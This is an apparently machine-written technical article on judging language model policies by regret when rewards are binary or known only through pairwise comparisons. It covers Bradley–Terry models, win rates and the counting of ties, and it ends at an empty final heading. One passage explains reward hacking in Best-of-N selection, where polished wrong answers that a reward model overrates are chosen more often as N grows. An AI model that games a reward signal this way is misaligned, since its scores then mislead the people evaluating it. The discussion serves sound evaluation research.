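# Regret against a comparator policy: judging language models when the true reward is binary or known only through pairwise comparisons

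## The terms needed: policies, rewards and regret

In machine learning, regret is the amount by which one decision-maker's score falls short of a chosen rival's on the same task. To grade a language model, or a procedure built around one, researchers choose a policy worth matching, score both, and subtract. Scoring is the hard part, because for most of what people ask of a language model, nobody has a number for how good an answer is. Sometimes an answer can only be marked right or wrong. Often the only information available is somebody's opinion that one answer is better than another.

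### Policies and rewards

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It builds the response from short pieces of text, drawing each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt and on everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces drawn gives the probability of the whole response. A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions that earn reward.

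Two prompts will serve as running examples. One asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer is 5050, so a checker can mark any response right or wrong. In the other, a tenant asks how to tell their landlord that they have to move out early. This prompt has no answer key, but a judge can compare two responses and pick the better one.

The true reward, r\*, measures the quality we care about in a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of how to pick a good response out of many, gives three examples: passing a proof checker, passing software tests and agreeing with human preference. For the maths question, r\* is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For the advice request, it is a number that nobody observes, if it exists at all. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N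 for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that r\* means anything beyond a ranking when comparisons are the only evidence.

In place of the true reward, developers use a reward model, r̂, a learned score that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They usually train it on comparisons. This needs some assumption about how a judge's choices relate to the hidden rewards, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference:

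P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the judge prefers A with probability 0.73. The judge is noisy, but how often a response wins indicates how much better it is. A response that wins 73 times in 100 is a little better than its rival, and one that wins 99 times in 100 is much better. Training then fits the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, which compares two ways of training on human preferences, states the assumption that a latent reward function exists and that preferences arise from it by this law, though real judges may not follow it.

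### Best-of-N and reward hacking

A reward model is useful even to someone who cannot retrain the language model, because they can use it to choose among several responses. Best-of-N samples N responses independently from the language model, called the reference model or π_ref, and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. This procedure is also a policy, since it maps a prompt to a random response, so regret can grade it as well as the language model.

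Suppose the reference model gets the sum right 40% of the time. With a perfect scorer, Best-of-4 fails only when all four responses are wrong, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. It therefore succeeds about 87% of the time, more than double the rate for a single response, without changing the model.

Now suppose that one response in a thousand is a polished derivation of a wrong answer, and that the reward model scores it above every correct response but makes no other mistakes. (The numbers are invented.) This hardly matters at N = 4, and at N = 20 the success rate is about 98%. At N = 1,000, however, the batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one polished error, and whenever it does, a polished error gets the highest score and is returned. The success rate drops to 37%, slightly worse than taking a single response without scoring it, even though the average reward-model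 score of the returned response has kept rising with N.

This is reward hacking, a gain in reward-model score without a gain in true reward. Huang and colleagues observed it on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. As N increased, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell, but the reward-model score of its answers stayed high, so an evaluator who looked only at r̂ would have missed the decline.

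### Regret as a difference from a comparator

Write S(π) for the score of a policy π, whatever the score may be. The candidate policy, π̂, is the one under judgement. The comparator, π\*, is the policy whose score serves as the standard. Then

regret of π̂ = S(π\*) − S(π̂)

In the expected-reward form, which Huang and colleagues use, the score is the mean true reward of the policy's responses, J(π) = E[r\*(y)] with the response y drawn from π, and so

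expected-reward regret of π̂ = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

On the maths question, each reward is 0 or 1, so the mean reward is the success rate. With the slightly faulty scorer and a comparator that is right 95% of the time, regret is 0.08 for Best-of-4, about −0.03 for Best-of-20 and 0.58 for Best-of-1,000.

The negative value is correct, because the comparator π\* need not be the best possible policy, and a candidate may beat it. The asterisk can be read as "the optimal policy", and some authors define π\* that way. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* measures the distance to an optimal policy and calls it the "suboptimality gap", which can never fall below zero.

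These formulas are for a single prompt. For a collection, one averages the formulas' values over the prompts. For the advice request, the expected reward is the mean of a number that nobody has seen, so Sriraman and Block instead score policies by win rate, which is how often a policy's response beats one from a fixed opponent.

### Why subtract anything?

A raw score isn't enough to judge the candidate, because it depends on both how good the policy is and how hard the task is. A success rate of 60% is poor for summing the first hundred numbers but would be astonishing on a list of unsolved problems.

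The idea is older than language models, and its cleanest version comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must predict and learn at the same time. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) starts with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Suppose a player's average loss is 0.083 per round. If the adversary draws the numbers uniformly at random, nobody can do better in expectation, because even a player who knows the distribution can do no better than guess its mean, and the expected loss is then the variance, 1/12. If the adversary picks 0.3 every time, the same average loss is poor, because always guessing 0.3 would give a loss of zero. Subtracting the best strategy's loss from the player's corrects for how hard the numbers were to guess.

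Orabona then drops the assumption that the numbers come from any distribution. The standard becomes the best single guess in hindsight, and over T rounds the regret is

Σ (x_t − y_t)² − min over x of Σ (x − y_t)²

where x_t is the guess and y_t the number in round t. One might expect this to be hopeless against an adversary who is trying to make the player lose. It is not. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers seen so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the adversary does. That comes to less than 32 over a thousand rounds, or about 0.03 per round, and the figure per round goes to zero as the game goes on. The payments themselves may stay large for ever. What shrinks is the part that the best fixed guess would have avoided. In the general version Orabona replaces the best guess in hindsight with an arbitrary comparator, which the algorithm need not know.

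Orabona also traces the history of the term "regret". In 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions, Leonard Savage proposed subtracting the utility of an action from the utility of the best action in the same state of the world. Savage called this difference "loss" and disliked "regret", which he found "charged with emotion". John Milnor seems to have suggested the word that same year. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

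Online learning explains why we subtract, but offline reinforcement learning better explains why we measure against a chosen comparator even though everyone wants the optimum. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must work from records someone else has collected and cannot try anything out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple choice between actions, which is easy to recast as a choice between medical treatments.

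Say a hospital's files hold 10,000 patients on treatment A, of whom 60% recovered, and four patients on treatment B, of whom three recovered. Going by the raw averages one would choose B, on the strength of four people. A cautious learner instead computes for each treatment a lower confidence bound L, a value that the true recovery rate R very probably exceeds, and chooses the treatment with the highest L. Here L might be 0.59 for A and 0.2 for B, so the learner chooses A. Call the chosen treatment â. For any treatment a, provided the bounds hold,

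R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − L(â) ≤ R(a) − L(a)

The first step holds because L(â) is no higher than R(â), and the second because â has the highest lower bound. So the learner's regret against a is at most the distance between a's true rate and its lower bound. This is true for any treatment a, not just the best one. Against A, which the files cover well, the guarantee is tight, a couple of percentage points at most. Against B it is nearly useless. If B's true recovery rate is 90%, the learner's regret against B is 30 points, but the guarantee only limits it to 70, and no better method could fix that with data on only four patients.

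The same reasoning extends from single actions to policies. Jiang and Xie bound the regret against a comparator by a quantity that shrinks roughly as √(C/n), where n is the number of records and C measures how thinly the records cover what the comparator does. The bound for the cautious method depends only on coverage of the comparator, whereas simpler methods depend on coverage of the worst-covered policy in the whole class under consideration. The cautious method's guarantee can therefore still be useful when the records do not cover the optimal policy, because we can choose another comparator that they do cover. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the same theory, concludes that when the data cover only a single policy, the goal has to change from approximating the optimum to doing about as well as that policy.

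Someone choosing among a language model's responses is in much the same position, with the reference model in place of the hospital's files. A reward model that is accurate on the responses the reference model usually writes may be badly wrong on those it almost never writes, and nobody can select a response that never appears in the sample. A fair comparator therefore favours responses that the reference model produces reasonably often, a property called coverage. The idea comes directly from offline reinforcement learning, and Nan Jiang is also one of Huang's co-authors.

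### Other things called regret

Regret has at least three other meanings in related work, and it is easy to misapply a result about one to another. In dueling bandits, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, and regret accumulates over all rounds. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) adds up the average shortfall of the two chosen options in each round. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also defines a weak version that counts only the better option of each pair. Neither is the gap between two finished policies on a prompt. Regret can also be part of a hypothesis about how people form preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that a person comparing two stretches of behaviour favours the one that departs less from optimal decisions, and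 not simply the one that collects more reward along the way. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward so far, but most people would prefer the second. Their formula is logistic, like Bradley–Terry, with regret in place of reward. Lastly, regret can be a training signal. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, train a model using negative regret, computed for each step of a response, as the score, and they add a footnote to distinguish this from cumulative regret.

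### Two papers, two verdicts

The two central papers on regret as a measure of a finished policy also supplied the definitions above. Huang, Block and colleagues ask how small the expected-reward regret can get when the reward model has a given mean squared error, and how many samples that takes. They find that Best-of-N is suboptimal in general, even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block ask the same questions about win-rate regret, but they measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner of a pair. Under these measures, they find that a well-tuned Best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results do not contradict each other, because the theorems concern different kinds of regret and make different assumptions about the reward model.

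## What binary and pairwise feedback reveal about reward

If two reward functions would produce the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can tell them apart. If a policy's regret is large under one and small under the other, the feedback cannot determine its regret. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under this test, feedback suffices for a task if every reward function compatible with an infinite amount of it leads to the same result. The task here is to compare policies by their mean true reward, and whether the feedback suffices depends on whether it consists of measurements, right-or-wrong labels, noise-free comparisons or noisy ones.

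### Measurements and labels

Sometimes the reward is a measurable quantity, such as the minutes of work a response saves, and regret is then also measured in minutes. The measurements do not need a meaningful zero, because a constant added to every reward appears in both policies' mean rewards and cancels in the subtraction.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to get a quantity of this kind for ordinary chat responses by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They gathered over 25,000 such judgements, and annotators reported that naming a price took only about 6–10% longer than naming a winner. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on who won, so the prices contain information that the choices lack. The prices may not measure value well, though, since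 no money changed hands and people can be careless with imaginary money.

Right-or-wrong labels are cruder but need no such care. On the maths question the mean reward is the success rate, which has a plain meaning. It is also robust in a way that other mean rewards are not. Suppose someone insists that a wrong answer is worth −3 and a correct one 7. A policy with success rate s then has a mean reward of −3 + 10s. Every regret becomes ten times larger, but no two policies change places, and the same holds for any other pair of values that puts the correct answer on top. (Win-rate regret is also just a rescaled version of success-rate regret here, so little hangs on the choice between them.)

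This works only for one prompt at a time. An average over many prompts counts a wrong sum and a wrong drug dose equally, and we can't tell from the labels whether they should count equally.

Binary labels also lack gradation. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, mention models that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. If the task is to sum the integers from 1 to 100, a response that derives 5050 from the formula and one that reaches it through two errors that cancel both earn 1. Judging the derivation requires a different true reward, such as a proof checker's verdict.

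A reward model r̂ returns real numbers even when the true reward is binary. A score of 0.8 can be read at best as an 80% chance that the response is correct, not as partial correctness. Averaging r̂ over a policy's responses gives the policy's success rate only if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities on the responses it produces. The polished errors in the previous section show how badly calibration can fail.

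### Noise-free comparisons fix only the order

An ideal judge of responses to the tenant's request always picks the one with the higher true reward. If we replace every reward r with h(r), where h is any strictly increasing function, the judge's choices stay the same, because r(y) > r(y′) exactly when h(r(y)) > h(r(y′)). Doubling the rewards, exponentiating them, or stretching the top of the scale a thousandfold can therefore change the mean reward greatly without changing any comparison.

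Suppose an opponent's responses always earn 1. Policy A earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, while policy B earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. If the 10 is changed to 2.5, the four possible rewards keep the same order, so the judge cannot detect the change.

| | Win rate against the opponent | Mean reward if B's good response earns 10 | Mean reward if it earns 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
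| Policy A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If B is the comparator and A the candidate, A's expected-reward regret is 2.2 on the first scale and −0.8 on the second, while its win-rate regret is −0.5 on both. B has the higher mean reward whenever its good response has a reward above 4.5. The comparisons fit a reward of 4 as well as they fit 5, so they can't determine which policy has the higher mean.

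We would need to know whether a 40% chance of B's good response is worth more than a 90% chance of A's. If a judge answered enough questions about such gambles consistently, the answers would determine the rewards up to the choice of unit and zero, by a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that Skalse and colleagues carry over to reward learning. But annotators see two responses rather than two policies, so they are never asked these questions.

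Two impossibility theorems limit what training on pairwise comparisons can guarantee. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only the winner of each comparison can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Zhao and colleagues treat training as choosing which of a model's m existing strategies to use for each query. They show that for any comparison-based training method, even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons, there is some utility function for which the best achievable model has a higher mean utility than the trained model by a factor on the order of √m. In their simplest example, a compromise strategy comes second on each of three queries and has the highest total utility, but a method that adds up ranks does not choose it.

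Comparisons are still useful for choosing responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because the top response in a batch is the same under r and under h(r). They are right, and Best-of-N depends only on the ranking. But a ranking of responses is not enough to compare policies by their mean reward. A policy is a distribution over responses, so comparing two means requires knowing how much a few excellent responses make up for many poor ones.

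### The noise contains the missing information

It would be too quick to conclude that mean reward is meaningless whenever comparisons are the only evidence. Real judges are noisy, and a defender of mean reward can say that their noise is exactly what makes the size of a gap measurable. With p for the probability that response y beats response y′, the Bradley–Terry formula rearranges to

log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(y) − r(y′)

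The left-hand side is the log-odds of winning, which anyone can estimate by repeating the comparison often enough. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, draws the consequence that under this assumption the ideal scoring function is the true reward itself. (A constant added to every reward remains undetermined, but regret does not depend on it.)

In the earlier example, a judge of this kind would prefer B's good response 99.99% of the time if it earns 10, because its gap over the opponent is 9. If it earns 2.5, the gap is 1.5 and it wins 82% of the time. A noise-free judge would record a win every time in both cases, but this judge's win rates easily distinguish the two rewards.

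The whole regret can be recovered in the same way. Against the opponent, B's responses have log-odds of 9 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, an average of 3.0. A's have log-odds of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.8. The difference, 2.2, is A's expected-reward regret. So if Bradley–Terry holds, expected-reward regret is a real quantity that comparisons can determine, and the sceptic is wrong in principle. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are more informative about reward than noiseless ones, but add that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

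### What depends on the form of the noise

The link is the function that turns a reward gap into a probability of winning. It is logistic in Bradley–Terry, while Louis Thurstone's older model, published in 1927, uses the cumulative normal distribution. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats both as special cases of one framework. Either would be a reasonable guess about human judges. A response that wins 73% of the time is ahead by 1.0 under Bradley–Terry and by 0.62 under Thurstone, and one that wins 99% of the time is ahead by 4.6 or by 2.3. The models differ by more than a change of unit, because the second gap is 4.6 times the first under Bradley–Terry and 3.8 times under Thurstone.

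The choice of link can determine which policy is judged better. If the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, then a policy's average gap rises linearly with its average winning probability, which with the noisy judge in the example is 0.68 for A and 0.56 for B. A is therefore ahead under a linear link, although the same games against the opponent put B ahead under a logistic one.

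Games between other pairs can help to choose between links, because each link makes a prediction about how gaps add up. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.6, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.7. Response 1 must then beat response 3 with probability 0.778 under Bradley–Terry, but 0.8 under a linear link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of winning depends on the reward gap through some fixed, non-decreasing link, which need not be known. If a prompt has at least three responses, and the gaps between them are varied enough, the requirement that gaps add up fixes the rewards up to one overall scale and a separate constant for each prompt. That is enough to rank policies by mean reward.

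This is a much better defence of mean reward than assuming the logistic function. It still assumes that the same link function applies to every prompt and pair, and it needs very good data. Thurstone's model predicts 0.782 where Bradley–Terry predicts 0.778, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of judgements of one pair. The links' predictions differ clearly only at large reward gaps, which are the hardest to measure.

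### Large gaps are out of reach

At a reward gap of 10, the weaker response wins with probability 1 / (1 + e¹⁰), or about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a thousand comparisons, the stronger response will very likely win every time. That result is compatible with any gap above about 6, and the best-fitting estimate of the gap is infinite.

Sun and colleagues derive the general rule that the error in the reward gap equals the error in the estimated probability p divided by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 at an even split and by about 22,000 at a reward gap of 10. They advise comparing responses that are close in reward. Sriraman and Block cite the same difficulty when they argue against expected reward, since the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model grows exponentially with the largest reward.

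This problem is less severe for two reasons. First, to rank A and B we only need to know whether the reward of B's good response is above 4.5, which under Bradley–Terry means it wins more than 97% of its games against the opponent. A thousand straight wins are enough to establish that, though A's regret could still be 1 or 1,000. Second, we can measure a large gap in stages. If nine responses are spaced evenly between the best and the worst, a gap of 10 becomes ten steps of 1, and a few hundred comparisons per step will measure each one reasonably well. But this requires suitable responses in between, and the link function must be right at every step, because any systematic error in it accumulates.

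A more basic problem in real datasets is that a typical pair of responses is compared only once, as Whitfill and Slocum, and also Sun and colleagues, point out. One comparison isn't enough to estimate how often one response would be preferred to the other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena in which 130 models played over 1.7 million games, more than 26,000 each on average, so Bradley–Terry scores there rest on plenty of evidence. A reward model has to pool information across responses it represents as similar, so any gap it estimates between two responses depends partly on that similarity.

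More data would also not settle whether Bradley–Terry rewards measure value. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases. In one, a response differs from its rival only by lacking an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, a response gives correct medical advice where its rival gives dangerous advice. Both responses win nearly every time, so Bradley–Terry assigns both a similar, very large reward gap. How often judges agree depends on how easy the difference is to see, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Bradley–Terry rewards therefore measure how noticeable differences are, and using them to measure value requires a further assumption.

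Pooling many judges makes the problem worse, because the response that wins most comparisons can have the lower average reward. Suppose three quarters of judges give response y a reward 1 higher than its rival's, the remaining quarter give it a reward 10 lower, and each judge follows Bradley–Terry. Then y wins 55% of comparisons, though its average reward across judges is 1.75 lower. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the general result that, unless the link is linear, pooled winning probabilities cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average value, even when there are only two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for any continuous preference model with at least two types of user, when the data do not record who made each judgement.

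### When a Bradley–Terry reward is justified

Whether Bradley–Terry fits a given dataset is partly a question of how someone put the dataset together. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded pairs of winner and loser, without assuming any hidden reward. They prove that if the winner and the loser are statistically independent of each other given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the score

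r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

where p₊(y) is the probability that y appears as a winner and p₋(y) the probability that it appears as a loser. Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry fits the preferences in a dataset, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preferences. A strong violation, such as a dataset in which every winner is an edited version of the loser, is a warning that the model may not fit.

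The theorem implies that Bradley–Terry can fit pairwise data well even when no real underlying reward produced them. If a developer draws every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, with no judge involved, Bradley–Terry will fit the pairs perfectly. The score will measure how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a response. This may be useful, but it isn't based on how strongly anyone preferred one response to another.

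When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still returns a score. It converges on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest, in a standard statistical sense, to the true ones. Pukdee and colleagues checked this with two artificial sets of preferences, one that obeyed Bradley–Terry and one that did not but had the same closest fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the same target in both cases, but the predicted winning probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first and 6.6 in the second. The scores alone gave no sign of the larger error in the second case. In the extreme case, judges prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. *Mind the Gap* notes that no assignment of rewards can then reproduce even the direction of all three preferences.

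Clear preferences make learning easier. Luo and colleagues study the regret of always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, compared with always choosing the best one. Without assumptions about how clear the preferences are, their bound on this regret is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error. They then introduce a parameter α between 0 and 1, which is higher when the best response rarely has a winning probability close to one half. With it, the exponent on the squared error rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α). Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without the assumption, 0.03 at α = 0.5 and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1.

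Pukdee and colleagues found that clarity is not enough on real data. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested all four on general instruction-following prompts. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many safety-related comparisons, learned larger reward gaps than the one trained on SHP, but it ordered only 74% of test pairs correctly, against 78% for SHP. The SHP pairs covered the differences that mattered in the test far better. (Four datasets are not many, and another reward model supplied the test labels.)

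These results concern ranking responses correctly. Clear preferences make it harder to estimate the size of reward gaps, because when one response always wins, we can't tell from the comparisons how much higher its reward is. The data that best support a ranking are therefore poor for estimating expected-reward regret.

### The argument that only win rate is grounded in preferences

Zhang and Ranganath ask which ways of scoring a policy use only the preference data, and they impose two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the policy and its opponent each always give their own fixed response. The score must then be an increasing function h of the probability that the policy's response wins. Otherwise a policy could get a high score for a response that judges reject.

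The second condition is prevalence-consistency. If a policy behaves like policy 1 with probability a and like policy 2 otherwise, its score must be the same weighted average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. This makes each comparison count in proportion to how often it would occur. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of old responses violates this condition, because the policy being evaluated may almost never write those responses.

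Their proposition is that a score satisfies both conditions if and only if it has the form

score of π = E[ h( P(y beats y′) ) ]

averaged over prompts, responses y from the policy and responses y′ from the opponent. The reason is simple. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response, and so is every opponent. The second condition therefore reduces any score to an average over single pairs, and the first says what the score of a single pair must be. If h leaves the probability as it is, this is the ordinary win rate. No hidden reward appears anywhere, so it makes sense even when preferences run in a circle.

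The proposition is correct, but it assumes a lot. Someone has to choose the opponent. The mixture condition excludes scores that penalise an unreliable policy more than its average warrants, and it closely resembles the axiom that leads von Neumann and Morgenstern to expected utility. Most importantly, the proposition does not specify h. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if h is the log-odds function and Bradley–Terry holds, the score is the mean reward minus a constant. The family they call win rates therefore includes expected reward when Bradley–Terry holds.

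The choice of h also matters. With the noisy judge and a good response worth 10, A has the higher ordinary win rate (0.68 to 0.56), but B has the higher average log-odds (3.0 to 0.8). Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry every increasing h leads to the same optimal policy, which always gives the best response. But the ranking of two imperfect policies, the kind people need to compare, can depend on h.

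For a noise-free judge who never declares a tie, the choice of h is harmless, because every probability is 0 or 1 and any h that is finite at those values only rescales the win rate. For noisy judges, the best reason to prefer the ordinary win rate is that it is easy to estimate. With one judgement per pair, the proportion of wins is an unbiased estimate of it, whereas the log-odds of a single judgement are plus or minus infinity.

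## Writing the regret as a success rate or a win rate

Two responses that both give 5050 are equally good, so neither beats the other, and anyone computing a win rate needs a rule for ties. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win. Let y be a response from a policy π, and let y′ be a response that the opponent q gives independently to the same prompt. The win rate of π against q is then

W_q(π) = P( r\*(y) > r\*(y′) ) + ½ P( r\*(y) = r\*(y′) )

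Sriraman and Block use this definition, as do Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, a mathematical study of how Best-of-N changes a model's responses. Under this definition, the two policies' scores always add up to 1, so a policy compared with itself scores ½.

Win-rate regret is the difference between two such scores against the same opponent:

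win-rate regret of π̂ = W_q(π\*) − W_q(π̂)

Computing the regret doesn't require comparing the candidate with the comparator directly, because each is compared only with the opponent q. If the comparator's win rate against q is 0.62 and the candidate's is 0.55, the regret is 0.07. In general, this does not determine how often the comparator would beat the candidate head to head. It does when q is the comparator itself, because the comparator's win rate is then ½ and the regret is ½ minus the candidate's win rate against it. Regret is negative whenever the candidate has a higher win rate against q than the comparator does.

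As with expected reward, we compute the regret for each prompt and then average over prompts, because it only makes sense to compare responses to the same prompt.

### When every response is right or wrong

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p and the opponent with probability p_q. The policy wins when it is right and the opponent is wrong, and the two tie when both are right or both are wrong:

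P(win) = p(1 − p_q)

P(tie) = p·p_q + (1 − p)(1 − p_q)

Adding the first to half of the second gives

W_q(π) = p(1 − p_q) + ½ [ p·p_q + (1 − p)(1 − p_q) ]

= p − p·p_q + ½ [ 1 − p − p_q + 2p·p_q ]

= ½ + (p − p_q)/2

Now write p\* for the comparator's success rate and p̂ for the candidate's. Subtracting one win rate from the other removes both the ½ and the opponent:

win-rate regret = (p\* − p̂)/2

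If a comparator is right 80% of the time and a candidate 70%, their win rates are 0.65 and 0.60 against an opponent that is right half the time, and 0.85 and 0.80 against one that is right 10% of the time. The win-rate regret is 0.05 in both cases, half the difference in success rates. Sriraman and Block say that win rate and expected reward coincide "up to a constant factor" when rewards are binary, and that factor is one half. It matters when comparing theorems, because a guarantee that win-rate regret is below 0.05 means that the success rate falls short by less than 0.10.

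The win rates would be hard to interpret without the subtraction, because even a perfect policy scores only 0.55 against an opponent that is right 90% of the time.

The result also holds across many prompts, even though hard prompts tend to be hard for both policies. When rewards are 0 or 1, the policy scores ½ + (r\*(y) − r\*(y′))/2 in a single game, in all four possible cases. The average over all games therefore depends only on the two average success rates, not on whether the policies fail on the same prompts. So someone with an answer key doesn't need to compare responses head to head. They can subtract one policy's success rate from the other's, and halve the difference if they want it in win-rate units.

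A ranking based on pairwise comparisons can disagree with the ranking by accuracy when the outputs being compared are not binary. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) ranks nine classifiers of toxic comments by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between them. At first, the winner of each comparison was the classifier whose numerical output was closer to the correct label. Some classifiers output only 0 or 1, so they beat classifiers with intermediate outputs whenever both outputs would round to the correct label, and the ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with the ranking by accuracy. When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every output to 0 or 1 and split the ties, the correlation rose to 0.93. By the formula above, the rankings should agree perfectly if every comparison is counted, but they sampled only a few hundred comparisons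 per pair of classifiers, and most of those were ties.

### Why ties should count half

The opponent cancels only because a tie earns exactly half a win. If a tie earned some other credit c, the same algebra would give

regret = (p\* − p̂) × [ (1 − c) − (1 − 2c)·p_q ]

and p_q disappears only at c = ½. Leaving ties out altogether is no better. In a hundred games between a policy that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time, we expect the stronger one to win 40, lose 10 and tie 50. With half credit its win rate is 0.65. If we drop the ties, it has won 40 of 50 games, or 0.80.

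| Treatment of ties | Opponent's success rate | Comparator (right 80%) | Candidate (right 70%) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 50% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Half a win | 10% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Dropped | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Dropped | 10% | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.018 |
| No credit | 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| No credit | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

With ties dropped, the candidate looks more than five times as close to the comparator against the weak opponent as against the stronger one, though neither policy has changed. Dropping ties is partly defensible because, on a single prompt, the odds of winning a decisive game are the policy's odds of being right divided by the opponent's, so the opponent cancels if we subtract log-odds instead of win rates. But the difference in log-odds is a different measure of regret, and the opponent no longer cancels once we pool prompts.

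Suppose there are two prompts, an easy one that the opponent always gets right and a hard one that it always gets wrong. Policy A always solves the easy prompt and solves the hard one 10% of the time, so its success rate is 55%. Policy B solves each prompt 80% of the time, so its success rate is 80%. If ties are dropped, A's win rate is 100%, because it never loses, and B's is 80%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 52.5% and B's is 65%, which matches the order of their success rates.

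Medical statisticians face this problem in clinical trials when they compare each treated patient with each control patient. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* gives three standard measures. The win ratio divides wins by losses and ignores ties, the win odds first add half the ties to each side, and the net benefit is the share of wins minus the share of losses. In the TRILUMINATE heart-valve trial, according to *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, the treatment had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio is therefore 1.48 and the win odds are 1.28, which correspond to win rates of 0.60 and 0.56. The net benefit avoids the factor of ½ in the binary formula, because the difference between two policies' net benefits is exactly p\* − p̂.

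Evaluations of language models differ in how they count ties. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, has counted each tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does the same before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow for ties, although statisticians have extended the model to give them their own probability. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This makes little difference there, because only 4 of 168 pairs tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. It would have made a much larger difference to Levtsov and Ustalov, whose rounding left 88% of comparisons tied.

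A tie may not be evidence that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena games in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were about 37% more common on the easiest queries and 35% more common on the most objective ones, but they were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. Rating systems usually move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang and colleagues skipped those updates, the ratings predicted game outcomes 1–3% better in relative terms.

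Tang and colleagues are right that a draw does not show equal ability. In the example above, a policy with an 80% success rate ties half its games against one with a 50% success rate. But half credit records only that the two did equally well in that game, and the wins and losses in other games reveal the difference in ability. Their argument is a reason to change how ratings respond to draws, which is separate from how a win rate is defined. Their data also raise the concern that a user may declare a draw because they cannot see a difference, even though the true rewards may differ.

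### Judges who choose at random

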